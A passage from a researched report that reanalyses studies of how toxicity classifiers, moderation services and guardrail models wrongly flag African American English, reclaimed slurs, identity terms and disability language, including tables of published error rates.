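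Tonneau and colleagues examined the harmless tweets with the highest scores. Many were offensive but attacked no protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. Curated tests usually contain a much smaller share of such tweets than real discussions do, so precision looks better on those tests.

A search found no comparable test of late-2026 models on medical notes, teaching material or job advertisements. The nearest evidence is Wang and Song's test from September 2026, in which four current models all had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on short, artificial examples of hate speech. They did much better than the prompted models in the medical studies, though on an easier task. But if 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and such a model caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. If both error rates fell to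 1%, about 22% of its flags would be correct.

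## Whose dialect and in-group words are wrongly flagged?

Research on hate speech and toxicity detection has found that false flags are more common on posts in African American English and on posts that use a reclaimed slur for the writer's own group. The detectors treat certain words as signs of hostility, but these writers often use them without hostility.

### The same words from different speakers

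*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reprints the tweet "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker". A queer employee who writes this is wishing for company, but someone who has spent weeks complaining about the one queer person in the office could post the same sentence as a sarcastic insult.

"Queer" was a term of abuse before many of the people it insulted adopted it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) follow the philosopher Robin Jeshion in distinguishing pride reclamation from insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, the group presents the word as an acceptable name for itself, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, usually illustrated by the n-word, members use the word with each other as a sign of camaraderie but do not accept it as a name for the group.

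Whether an in-group word is hostile depends largely on who wrote it, which the text may not reveal. A detector that reads only the text must give identical sentences identical scores, however good its language model is. Suppose that members of a group post a sentence 80 times in friendship and outsiders post it 20 times as an insult. Flagging the sentence would produce 20 correct flags and 80 false ones, while not flagging it would miss all 20 insults.

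The text often contains clues, though. A writer who says "some of us" probably belongs to the group, and quotation marks suggest that the writer is quoting someone else. Spelling can help too. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, note that the n-word ending in "-er" is generally a racist insult, while African Americans typically use the "-a" form innocuously. But many white people also use the "-a" form, so spelling isn't conclusive.

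Inclusive-language checkers have the same problem when a term on their list is one that people use for themselves, as many autistic people do with "autistic person". Job advertisements and medical notes rarely contain reclaimed slurs, so the error rates below have little relevance to tools that check them. These rates are more relevant to tools that check posts, comments or workplace chat.

### African American English in the 2019 studies

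The best-known figures on dialect come from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train detectors. In one, crowdworkers had labelled 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, choosing "offensive" for 77% of them. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that had used census data and tweet locations to learn which words are typical of Black and white neighbourhoods. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled offensive (correlation 0.42).

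They then trained a neural network on these labels and tested it on tweets that were not in the training data. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. A network trained on the second collection, of about 100,000 tweets, labelled 26.0% of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

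On the first collection, the network was nevertheless more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Both facts can be true only if the crowdworkers had labelled at least 87% of the African American English tweets offensive. A network that labelled every tweet in the dialect offensive would usually have matched the crowdworkers' labels, and anyone who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it favoured Black writers.

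The bias probably entered in several steps. The collectors of that data set searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, an online list of hate terms. Davidson and colleagues explain that some of those words are common in African American English, so the search over-represented that dialect. Crowdworkers then labelled the tweets without knowing who had written them, and marked many casual expressions as offensive. The network learned to associate the words in those tweets with offence, and so flagged them in new tweets. Perspective API, which also learned from crowdworkers' labels, showed a similar pattern. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary way of saying the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

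Sap and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers contributed to this bias by varying what they told new workers about 1,351 tweets. Workers told nothing about the author judged that an African American English tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. That share fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment still suggests that part of the bias came from having workers judge tweets without information about the author.

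Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was limited to a few data sets. They trained five simple classifiers, each on a different collection of labelled tweets, using counts of words and short phrases. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by users whose language was mostly typical of Black or of white neighbourhoods.

| What the classifier looked for (year of training data) | Flagged, Black-aligned tweets | Flagged, white-aligned tweets |
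|---|---|---|
| Sexism (2016) | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Sexism, labelled by activists (2016) | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Offensive language (2017) | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Harassment (2017) | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Abuse (2018) | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Hate speech (2018) | 11.1% | 6.1% |

Better-informed annotators may not solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the tweets in the second row, and the resulting classifier still flagged Black-aligned tweets about twice as often.

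These are rates of flagging, and nobody had checked which flags were wrong. Black-aligned tweets contained the "-a" form of the n-word 15 times as often as white-aligned ones, which might explain much of the gap. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets that contained it. Among these, the classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled fewer Black-aligned tweets than white-aligned ones as hate speech (58% against 65%), reversing the earlier gap, and more as "offensive", a milder class (42% against 35%). Among tweets that contained a common insult for women, the 2018 classifier labelled Black-aligned ones as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Most gaps narrowed in these comparisons but did not close, which suggests that the classifiers had learned to penalise other features of the dialect.

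The two studies have different weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues compared the groups on tweets that had no labels. Sap and colleagues tested against the same labels they suspected of bias. If crowdworkers had wrongly labeled a friendly tweet offensive and the network flagged it, the test counted the flag as correct, so 46.3% may understate the rate of false flags. Researchers have since designed training methods that weaken the link between dialect and label, such as the one in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020).

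### Dialect in newer models

A search found no study that measures how often current models wrongly flag African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review from October 2026, still takes its main figures on dialect from the two 2019 studies. Those figures describe small classifiers trained on particular sets of labelled tweets. A prompted model in 2026 has been trained on far more African American English, and not necessarily on those labels, so its error rate could be very different.

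Research on related tasks gives some reason to expect that a gap remains. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested how well models recognise emotions in tweets. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, missed joy in African American English 3.5 to 4 times as often as in General American English. A model that misses friendliness might also be more likely to label text as hostile, but the study did not test flagging.

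Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment on housing by the computer scientists Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten open-weight models assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly the models linked each variety with words such as "reliable" and "shady". They found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

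A researcher could test moderation with the same design by writing harmless messages in two dialects, having speakers of both confirm that the meaning is the same, and comparing how often a detector flags each version. This would remove the main doubt about the 2019 figures, because the two sets of messages would be equally harmless.

### Reclaimed slurs when the author is known

Dorn and colleagues included the author's identity in their test. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They chose posts that seemed to use a slur without contempt, even though Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, had scored them as highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight LGBTQ+ slurs in turn, giving 872 possible texts.

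Six gender-queer annotators (here including transgender and non-binary people) judged whether the posts were harmful. Two of them judged each post twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group named by the slur and then assuming that the author did not. The researchers discarded 88 cases in which the two gave opposite answers. The annotators found 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% harmful when they assumed an outsider.

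The definition of harm explains part of this difference. An outsider's post counted as harmful if it used a slur pejoratively, attacked a minority or met any of seven other conditions, but an insider's post counted only if it caused reasonable fear of injury or defended an oppressive system. Within those rules, annotators also considered how the slur was used, objecting more often when an insider applied it to someone else and less often when an outsider quoted it or recalled hearing it.

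These percentages show why a platform needs to know who its users are. If in-group members write nine in ten of such posts, about 22% will be harmful (0.9 × 15.5% + 0.1 × 82.4%). By the rule in the previous section, flagging them all would make sense only if a miss did at least 3.5 times as much harm as a false flag. If in-group members write half of them, 49% will be harmful, and a miss would need to do only slightly more harm than a false flag.

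The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all released by 2023, along with Detoxify and Perspective API. The first prompt gave the three language models the definition of harm but did not mention the author. On in-group posts, GPT-3.5 had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.18. With 15.5% of posts harmful, those two figures are enough to estimate how many harmless posts it flagged. In 1,000 posts:

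- 155 are harmful and 845 are harmless.
- GPT-3.5 flags 97% of the harmful posts, or about 150.
- Those 150 are 18% of all its flags, so it makes about 835 flags (150 ÷ 0.18).
- The other 685 flags fall on harmless posts, and 685 ÷ 845 is 81%.

By this calculation, GPT-3.5 flagged about four-fifths of the harmless posts. The paper also reports results for 464 posts whose wording made clear that the author was in-group, and there the share is lower, at about 59%. Every model's published recall on these posts is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so 15 of them must have been harmful and the other 449 harmless. GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the harmful posts, and its precision of 0.05 implies that it flagged about 280 posts in total, about 266 of them harmless.

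The two results contradict each other. The researchers scored 752 in-group posts, and the first calculation implies that 628 of them were flagged. If 280 of those flagged posts were among the 464 clear cases, the other 348 would have to be among the remaining 288 posts, which is impossible. Fewer than 15.5% of the scored posts must therefore have been harmful, and the true rate of false flags was probably closer to 60% than 80%.

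The smaller set also allows a comparison of the prompts. This table converts the published precision and recall into approximate rates, rounded to the nearest 5%:

| Model | Author not mentioned | Prompt says the author is in-group | Same, with four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 15 harmful, 60% of harmless | 12 of 15, 35% | 11 of 15, 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 of 15, 45% | 13 of 15, 45% | 11 of 15, 15% |
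| Mistral 7B | 11 of 15, 30% | 6 of 15, 10% | 5 of 15, 5% |
| Detoxify | 9 of 15, 50% | – | – |
| Perspective API | 7 of 15, 20% | – | – |

Dorn and colleagues conclude that the language models do worst on posts with clear signs of in-group authorship, because precision and F1 are lowest there. This is at least partly because only 3% of these posts were harmful, so even a moderate rate of false flags produces very low precision. GPT-3.5 doesn't appear to have flagged a larger share of harmless posts here than among other posts. But these posts had clear signs that their writers belonged to the group, and a model that used those signs would have flagged far fewer of the harmless ones.

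Stating the author's identity helped GPT-3.5, which flagged many fewer harmless posts but missed two more harmful ones. It made no visible difference to Llama 2 until the prompt also contained worked examples, each with a short explanation. Mistral mostly flagged fewer posts, both harmful and harmless. With only 15 harmful posts, one changed answer moves recall by about seven percentage points, so the results for misses are much less certain than those for false flags. The paper's discussion mentions an average fall of 19.8% in F1 when the prompt identifies the author as in-group, but its table of results shows no such fall.

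On posts from outsiders, the models made the opposite error and missed many harmful posts. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 64% of the harmful posts, Llama 2 54% and Mistral 32%, and neither toxicity classifier caught more than 47%. The language models' precision was about 0.8, no better than picking posts at random, because 82.4% of these posts were harmful. When the prompt said that an outsider had written the post, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each caught 80%, while Mistral fell to 20%. Precision stayed at about 0.8, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 flagged more of the outsiders' posts but were no better at telling a hostile post from a quotation.

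The models' scores also depended heavily on which slur filled the blank. Without information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, but at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The slur's influence shrank as the prompts gave more context.

The researchers chose posts that one classifier had already scored as toxic, so the false flag rates would be lower on an ordinary sample of these users' tweets. Most platforms also could not copy the successful prompts, because they rarely know a user's gender or sexuality, and recording or guessing it could endanger people who keep it private for their safety.

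### Reclaimed slurs and Perspective's replacements

Later systems make the same kind of mistake. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw. The services flagged reclaimed slurs too often, as GLM-5.3-Flash did in Wang and Song's test.

Chance and Chang published a more detailed audit in November 2026. It uses 300 posts from social media and existing data sets, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the f-word) and an insult for women (the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, assuming that its author was also a member. By majority vote, they judged that about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense and that the rest were derogatory.

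Chance and Chang compared these labels with the output of Perspective API and eight newer models, all dating from 2024 or earlier. Four were the moderation systems described above: ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service. The other four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama 7B. The researchers expected the general-purpose models to do better, on the theory that specialised training had made the moderation systems less sensitive to context, but they found no consistent difference.

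All the models agreed poorly with the community labels. Across the three slurs together, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.30, with the highest agreement on the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every model scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and both needed extra definitions to do so.

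WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur. Llama Guard 3 classified both reclaimed and derogatory uses as hate. That category requires content to demean or dehumanise people, which friendly use of a slur within a group does not do, so flagging such posts contradicted the model's own definition of hate.

Chance and Chang then gave the models that accept instructions a longer prompt, which defined reclaimed use as expressing pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as expressing a low opinion. With this prompt, F1, with "reclaimed" as the positive class, rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation service but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. They left out Llama Guard and WildGuard because those models' output in this test did not depend on the prompt.

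The definitions probably helped some models by getting them to answer "reclaimed", which they had rarely done before. Gemma 2 almost never gave that answer with one of the two prompts, presumably the shorter one. Because more than half of the posts were reclaimed uses, almost any shift towards that answer would improve such a model's results. On the n-word, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 did better than such a shift alone would explain, since most of the labels they changed became correct. Llama 3.1 and WildLlama changed labels about as often, but more of their changes were wrong.

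The longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the community, as the annotators had, while the shorter prompt said nothing about the author. The models' task therefore differed from the annotators' until the second round. Chance and Chang credit the definitions with the change, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of the information about the author. Dorn and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 suggest that this information can matter on its own.

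The models' written explanations are little help in deciding between the two. The models repeated words from the definitions they were given, whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. A moderator who read such an explanation would learn little about the post, because it mostly repeats the policy.

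Chance and Chang raised ShieldGemma's F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64 by stating in its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation.

If ShieldGemma had understood the new rule, the probability it gave of a violation would have fallen for reclaimed posts and stayed put for derogatory ones. It fell for both:

| Posts | Average change, reclaimed | Average change, derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
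| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Overall, the scores of reclaimed posts fell about twice as far as those of derogatory posts. But for the n-word the two changes were almost equal, and for the b-word the scores of derogatory posts fell further. Most of the overall difference must therefore come from the f-word, the only slur for which the statement seems to have worked roughly as intended.

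A fall of 0.13 takes a post from 0.60 to 0.47, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the post loses its flag. A post at 0.90 falls to 0.77 and keeps its flag. Most of the posts were reclaimed, and ShieldGemma had flagged too many of these before the change, so lowering scores generally corrected more labels than it made wrong. An operator could have achieved much the same by raising the threshold, with the same risk of missing real abuse.

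The gain in F1 looks more impressive than it was. ShieldGemma's improved score of 0.64 is still below the 0.74 that a system would get by calling every post "reclaimed" and never flagging anything. That baseline is 2 × 0.59 ÷ 1.59, where 0.59 is the share of posts that are reclaimed.

### How far the audit can be trusted

With 100 posts for each slur, a kappa near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the differences between models on the n-word are too small to mean much. The general finding that no model came close to good agreement is more reliable.

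The results for the moderation systems also depend on how Chance and Chang interpreted their output. They counted Llama Guard's "unsafe" and WildGuard's "harmful request" as "derogatory", although neither system had been asked whether a slur was reclaimed. WildGuard's developers built it to check what people ask a chatbot. Its failure on tweets shows that a platform shouldn't use it on posts without changes, but is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job. The figures for OpenAI's moderation service need particular caution because Chance and Chang describe it as returning scores for each category, yet also report written labels and reasons from it. They attribute these to an "integrated configuration" that they don't explain.

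The labels themselves are a larger problem, because the annotators often disagreed. Chance and colleagues collected the labels from 21 people recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement, in which 0 means people agreed no more than if they had guessed. On whether a use was reclaimed at all, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, where the annotators were members of the Black community.

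Annotators sometimes disagreed because they had different background knowledge. One post joked that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it made no sense, and they gave the post opposite labels. In interviews, annotators also said their views of a word came from their upbringing and their own experience of hearing it.

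If six community members can't agree, their majority vote is a weak standard, and a seventh member might also score near zero against it. The models' poor results on the n-word therefore don't prove that they understand Black users' language less well than Black readers of the same isolated posts would. The posts may contain too little context. This explanation fits the ranking of the three slurs, since the b-word was easiest and the n-word hardest for both people and models.

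Better evidence of unequal treatment comes from another question in the same survey. Annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if the author was in-group and then if the author was an outsider. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. A smaller average gap means that Perspective's scores were closer to the community's wishes:

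| Slur | Average gap if the author is in-group | Average gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to what annotators wanted for outsiders than to what they wanted for Black users. It gave every such post at least 0.40, including a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname. In practice, it scored Black users' posts as if outsiders had written them. The f-word shows no such difference, although one of Perspective's worst errors with that word was on a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used it as British slang for a cigarette.

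The exact size of the gaps means little, because they are calculated as if Perspective's score were a probability, which it isn't. The contrast within the n-word row is more reliable, because both columns use the same scores for the same posts and differ only in who the annotators imagined had written them.

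## Is writing about marginalised groups flagged more often?

Classifiers sometimes wrongly flag a sentence just because it names a group, even if it contains no dialect or slurs. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that toxicity classifiers labelled "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. Researchers call this identity-term bias. It can affect anyone who writes about a group, whether or not they belong to it.

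### How a group's name becomes a warning sign

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to training data. They worked at Jigsaw, and their classifier had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled toxic or harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, which is enough to estimate how often a comment containing "gay" was toxic:

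3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5% = 58%

The same calculation for other words gives these rough figures:

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of its comments that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

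A classifier trained on these comments makes fewer errors if it treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity. In "I am a gay man", the other words give little evidence either way, so that word largely determines the score.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all ___" (toxic). They filled the blanks with many identity terms to produce 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. Phrases from the same template differ only in the identity term, so any difference in their scores must come from that term.

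They then tested their explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages with the most affected names to the training data. The AUC on the template phrases rose from 0.952 to 0.960. When they added the same number of random passages instead, it fell to 0.946. The gain was small, but it suggests that the classifier had lacked harmless passages containing those names.

### Does it still happen?

Although later language models take more account of the words around an identity term, *SS-BERT* (2021) cites research showing that BERT still paid too much attention to the terms themselves and neglected their context. Earlier tests for bias used sentences built from templates, which are short and artificial, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) used real comments instead.

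Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services using five million queries and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as counter-speech, which challenges hateful remarks and often has to repeat their wording.

All five services also missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. These misses and the false flags can both come from relying on group names and slurs. A detector that does so has few cues when a writer ranks people's worth by the melanin in their skin, an example Hartmann and colleagues take from an existing data set. The group is therefore less protected from hostile text that doesn't name it, and harmless text that mentions it is wrongly flagged.

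Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, judging by Wang and Song's September 2026 test. But the test used short, artificial texts, and real writing about a group varies much more.

### An audit of training filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues used real web text to audit guardrail models and training filters, which remove unwanted text before a new language model learns from it.

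The researchers took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin. They found some mentions by matching words and others by looking up named people's gender and country of birth on Wikidata, a public database.

The researchers ran four filters on the sentences: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, and two trained classifiers, Dolma's toxicity filter and HateBERT. They also ran three guardrail models with about 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, an academic model. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial", and they counted "controversial" as a flag.

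This table shows how often the sexual-word list and the guardrails flagged sentences about seven groups:

| Sentences that mention | Sexual-word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
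| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

All three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people at least 1.4 times as often as those about cisgender people, and they flagged sentences about women more often than those about men. The study's annotators would have kept one sentence that systems flagged, which describes a drag queen as a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera.

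The pattern is less uniform than Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% versus 5.7%), as did Dolma's classifier (20.5% versus 23.0%), and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than sentences about men.

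The guardrails also differed in what they flagged as harmful. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.60), but Llama Guard's agreement with them was only 0.34 and 0.30. On sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's flags concerned toxicity and the representation of groups.

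### What the group figures can support

Stranisci and colleagues measured these group rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the rates don't describe ordinary web text. On 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. Qwen3Guard would therefore be unlikely to flag two-thirds of typical posts about transgender people.

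The published rates also conflict with that description. If every sentence had a flag from at least one filter, the four filters' rates would total at least 100% for every group. For cisgender people they total 77.3% (5.7 + 48.5 + 23.0 + 0.1), so at least 22.7% of those sentences had no flag. The researchers may have used different sentences or thresholds for this part of the analysis.

Selecting sentences this way also makes groups hard to compare, because the filters may have selected different kinds of text about each group. The sexual-word list matched 76.8% of the transgender sentences and 48.5% of the cisgender ones. A guardrail that reacts to sexual vocabulary will flag more of the transgender sentences even if the word "transgender" has no effect on it.

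The table allows a rough test of this explanation. Suppose that Qwen3Guard flagged 89% of sentences with a listed sexual word and 1% of the others, whichever group they mentioned:

- Cisgender: 0.485 × 89% + 0.515 × 1% = 43.7% (published rate 43.6%)
- Transgender: 0.768 × 89% + 0.232 × 1% = 68.6% (published rate 68.3%)

Sexual vocabulary alone could therefore produce the whole gap. The same is true of MD-Judge, whose rates are 60% and 7%. For Llama Guard, sexual vocabulary could explain at most 12.5 of the 16.6 percentage points, or about three-quarters of the gap.

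This shows only that the explanation is possible, since the study doesn't compare the groups on sentences with similar content. Even if the explanation is right, that wouldn't make the flags correct. Stranisci and colleagues note that such lists also block sex education and harmless mentions of bodies and identities. A developer still needs to know which explanation is right, because adding harmless examples of the word "transgender" would do little to correct a model that flags sexual vocabulary.

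The Central American figures need even more caution. Sexual words appeared in 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, which is hard to believe if the sentences were varied. The slur list flagged only 0.2% of them and Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 8.1%, so the text was apparently sexual rather than abusive. Repeated pornographic advertising could explain these figures.

Matching names to the wrong people could also produce this result. If the software wrongly matched one common name to a person born in Honduras, it would label every sentence containing that name as Central American.

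The sample had at least 440 or so sentences, judging by percentages as small as 0.2% and 0.4%. But Stranisci and colleagues don't report how many websites those sentences came from or how many were near-copies. Their confidence intervals for the group rates also treat each sentence as independent, which makes them too narrow if the text is repetitive. Until someone checks the sources, these figures are poor evidence about how guardrails treat Central Americans.

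### What the annotators judged

Two linguistics students interning with the team, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

The students weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they could recommend keeping one that broke a guardrail's policy. For example, all three guardrails flagged an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad". The students recommended keeping it, and one wrote that sex workers could otherwise feel unrepresented. Those flags would be correct on a website that bans advertisements for sexual services. The 91.3% figure is therefore not the share of the guardrails' flags that were false.

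The researchers also deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. These are probably harder cases than the average flag, so the 91.3% figure doesn't apply to the guardrails' flags as a whole.

The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. These figures imply that both voted to remove about 9% of the 500 sentences and that at least one voted to remove about 24%. The reported share of guardrail flags they would remove is 8.7%, close to the share both rejected, which suggests that a sentence counted as "kept" unless both students rejected it. If one rejection had been enough to remove a sentence, the share kept would probably have been much lower than 91.3%.

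Stranisci and colleagues report the annotators' judgments by system but not by group. The study therefore shows that guardrails flagged more sentences about transgender people and women in this sample, but not that a larger share of those flags were false.

### When people describe discrimination against themselves

Someone who reports discrimination usually has to name a group and may have to repeat an insult. Researchers studied this using real posts from a neighbourhood social network in which people described their own experiences of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, flagged these posts as toxic disproportionately often compared with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race, so an unhappy subject alone doesn't explain the difference.

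Human users disproportionately flagged the posts about racism too. Replacing the algorithm with user reports would therefore not fix the problem, and a detector trained on those reports could learn the same bias. In a follow-up experiment, seeing such a post suppressed also had a negative effect on Black Americans who hadn't written it.

Tests on disability show similar mistakes. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared how disabled people and language models rated comments for ableism, on a scale up to 10. One comment, partly in capitals, said that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still affects them. Disabled people rated it 1.33, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it 6.6 and Llama 3.1 rated it 6.0.

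Small models had the same difficulty with the Reddit sentences about autism in *AUTALIC*. One writer described an organisation's view that autistic people are "broken", then rejected it in the next sentence. All the annotators judged the description harmless. The models labelled it anti-autistic, although the prompt included the sentences before and after it.

Rizvi and colleagues examined sentences on which the models disagreed with unanimous annotators. Llama 3 had flagged 42 that the annotators considered harmless. Of these, 34 contained words such as "burden", "harm" or "stupid", and 29 came from discussions within the autistic community. Many of the sentences in the study came from autism forums, so a large share of the harmless ones would have been community discussions anyway. The count of 29 therefore doesn't show that the model flagged such discussions more often than other text.

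### Disability words in sentiment and toxicity scores

In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) used templates like Dixon's to test disability terms on four sentiment tools, which score how positive or negative a text is, and two versions of the toxicity classifier Toxic-BERT. TextBlob, one of the sentiment tools, gave "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.5.

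The researchers also took real posts from Twitter and Reddit and replaced "disabled" or "disability" with other terms. The toxicity scores varied greatly with the kind of term:

| Replacement | Toxic-BERT, original version | Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" version |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday disability terms ("deaf", "autistic") | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Clinical terms ("hearing loss") | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Terms for non-disabled people ("neurotypical") | 0.08 | 0.06 |
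| Common adjectives ("new", "great") | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The rest of each post stayed the same, so the replacement must have caused the difference, as Mukund Srinath, one of the researchers, points out in Penn State's account of the work, Fetzer (2023), *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say*. Clinical terms barely raised the scores, so a post using "autistic" could score higher than the same post using "autism spectrum disorder".

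The size of the effect is less certain. The five everyday terms were "deaf", "blind", "autistic", "mentally handicapped" and "physically handicapped", and many style guides discourage the last two. Venkit and colleagues published averages across all five, so the two dated terms may account for much of the increase. On their template sentences, everyday terms raised the average toxicity score by only 0.06 in the original version and 0.10 in the "unbiased" one. Neither increase would push many harmless sentences over a threshold of 0.5.

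A sentiment score also doesn't measure whether wording is acceptable. But a company that used TextBlob to find negative comments would be biased from the start against any customer who mentioned being blind.

### Who recognises ableist wording?

Phutane and colleagues also measured what detectors miss. They collected 175 ableist comments, many of which disabled people had called out online, and 25 harmless ones. They asked 130 disabled people to rate samples of them and compared the ratings with those from three toxicity services and four language models, all from 2024 or earlier. Average scores on the 10-point scale were:

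| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, harmless comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Perspective API | 3.34 | – | – |
| Azure | 3.39 | – | – |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.03 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
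| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

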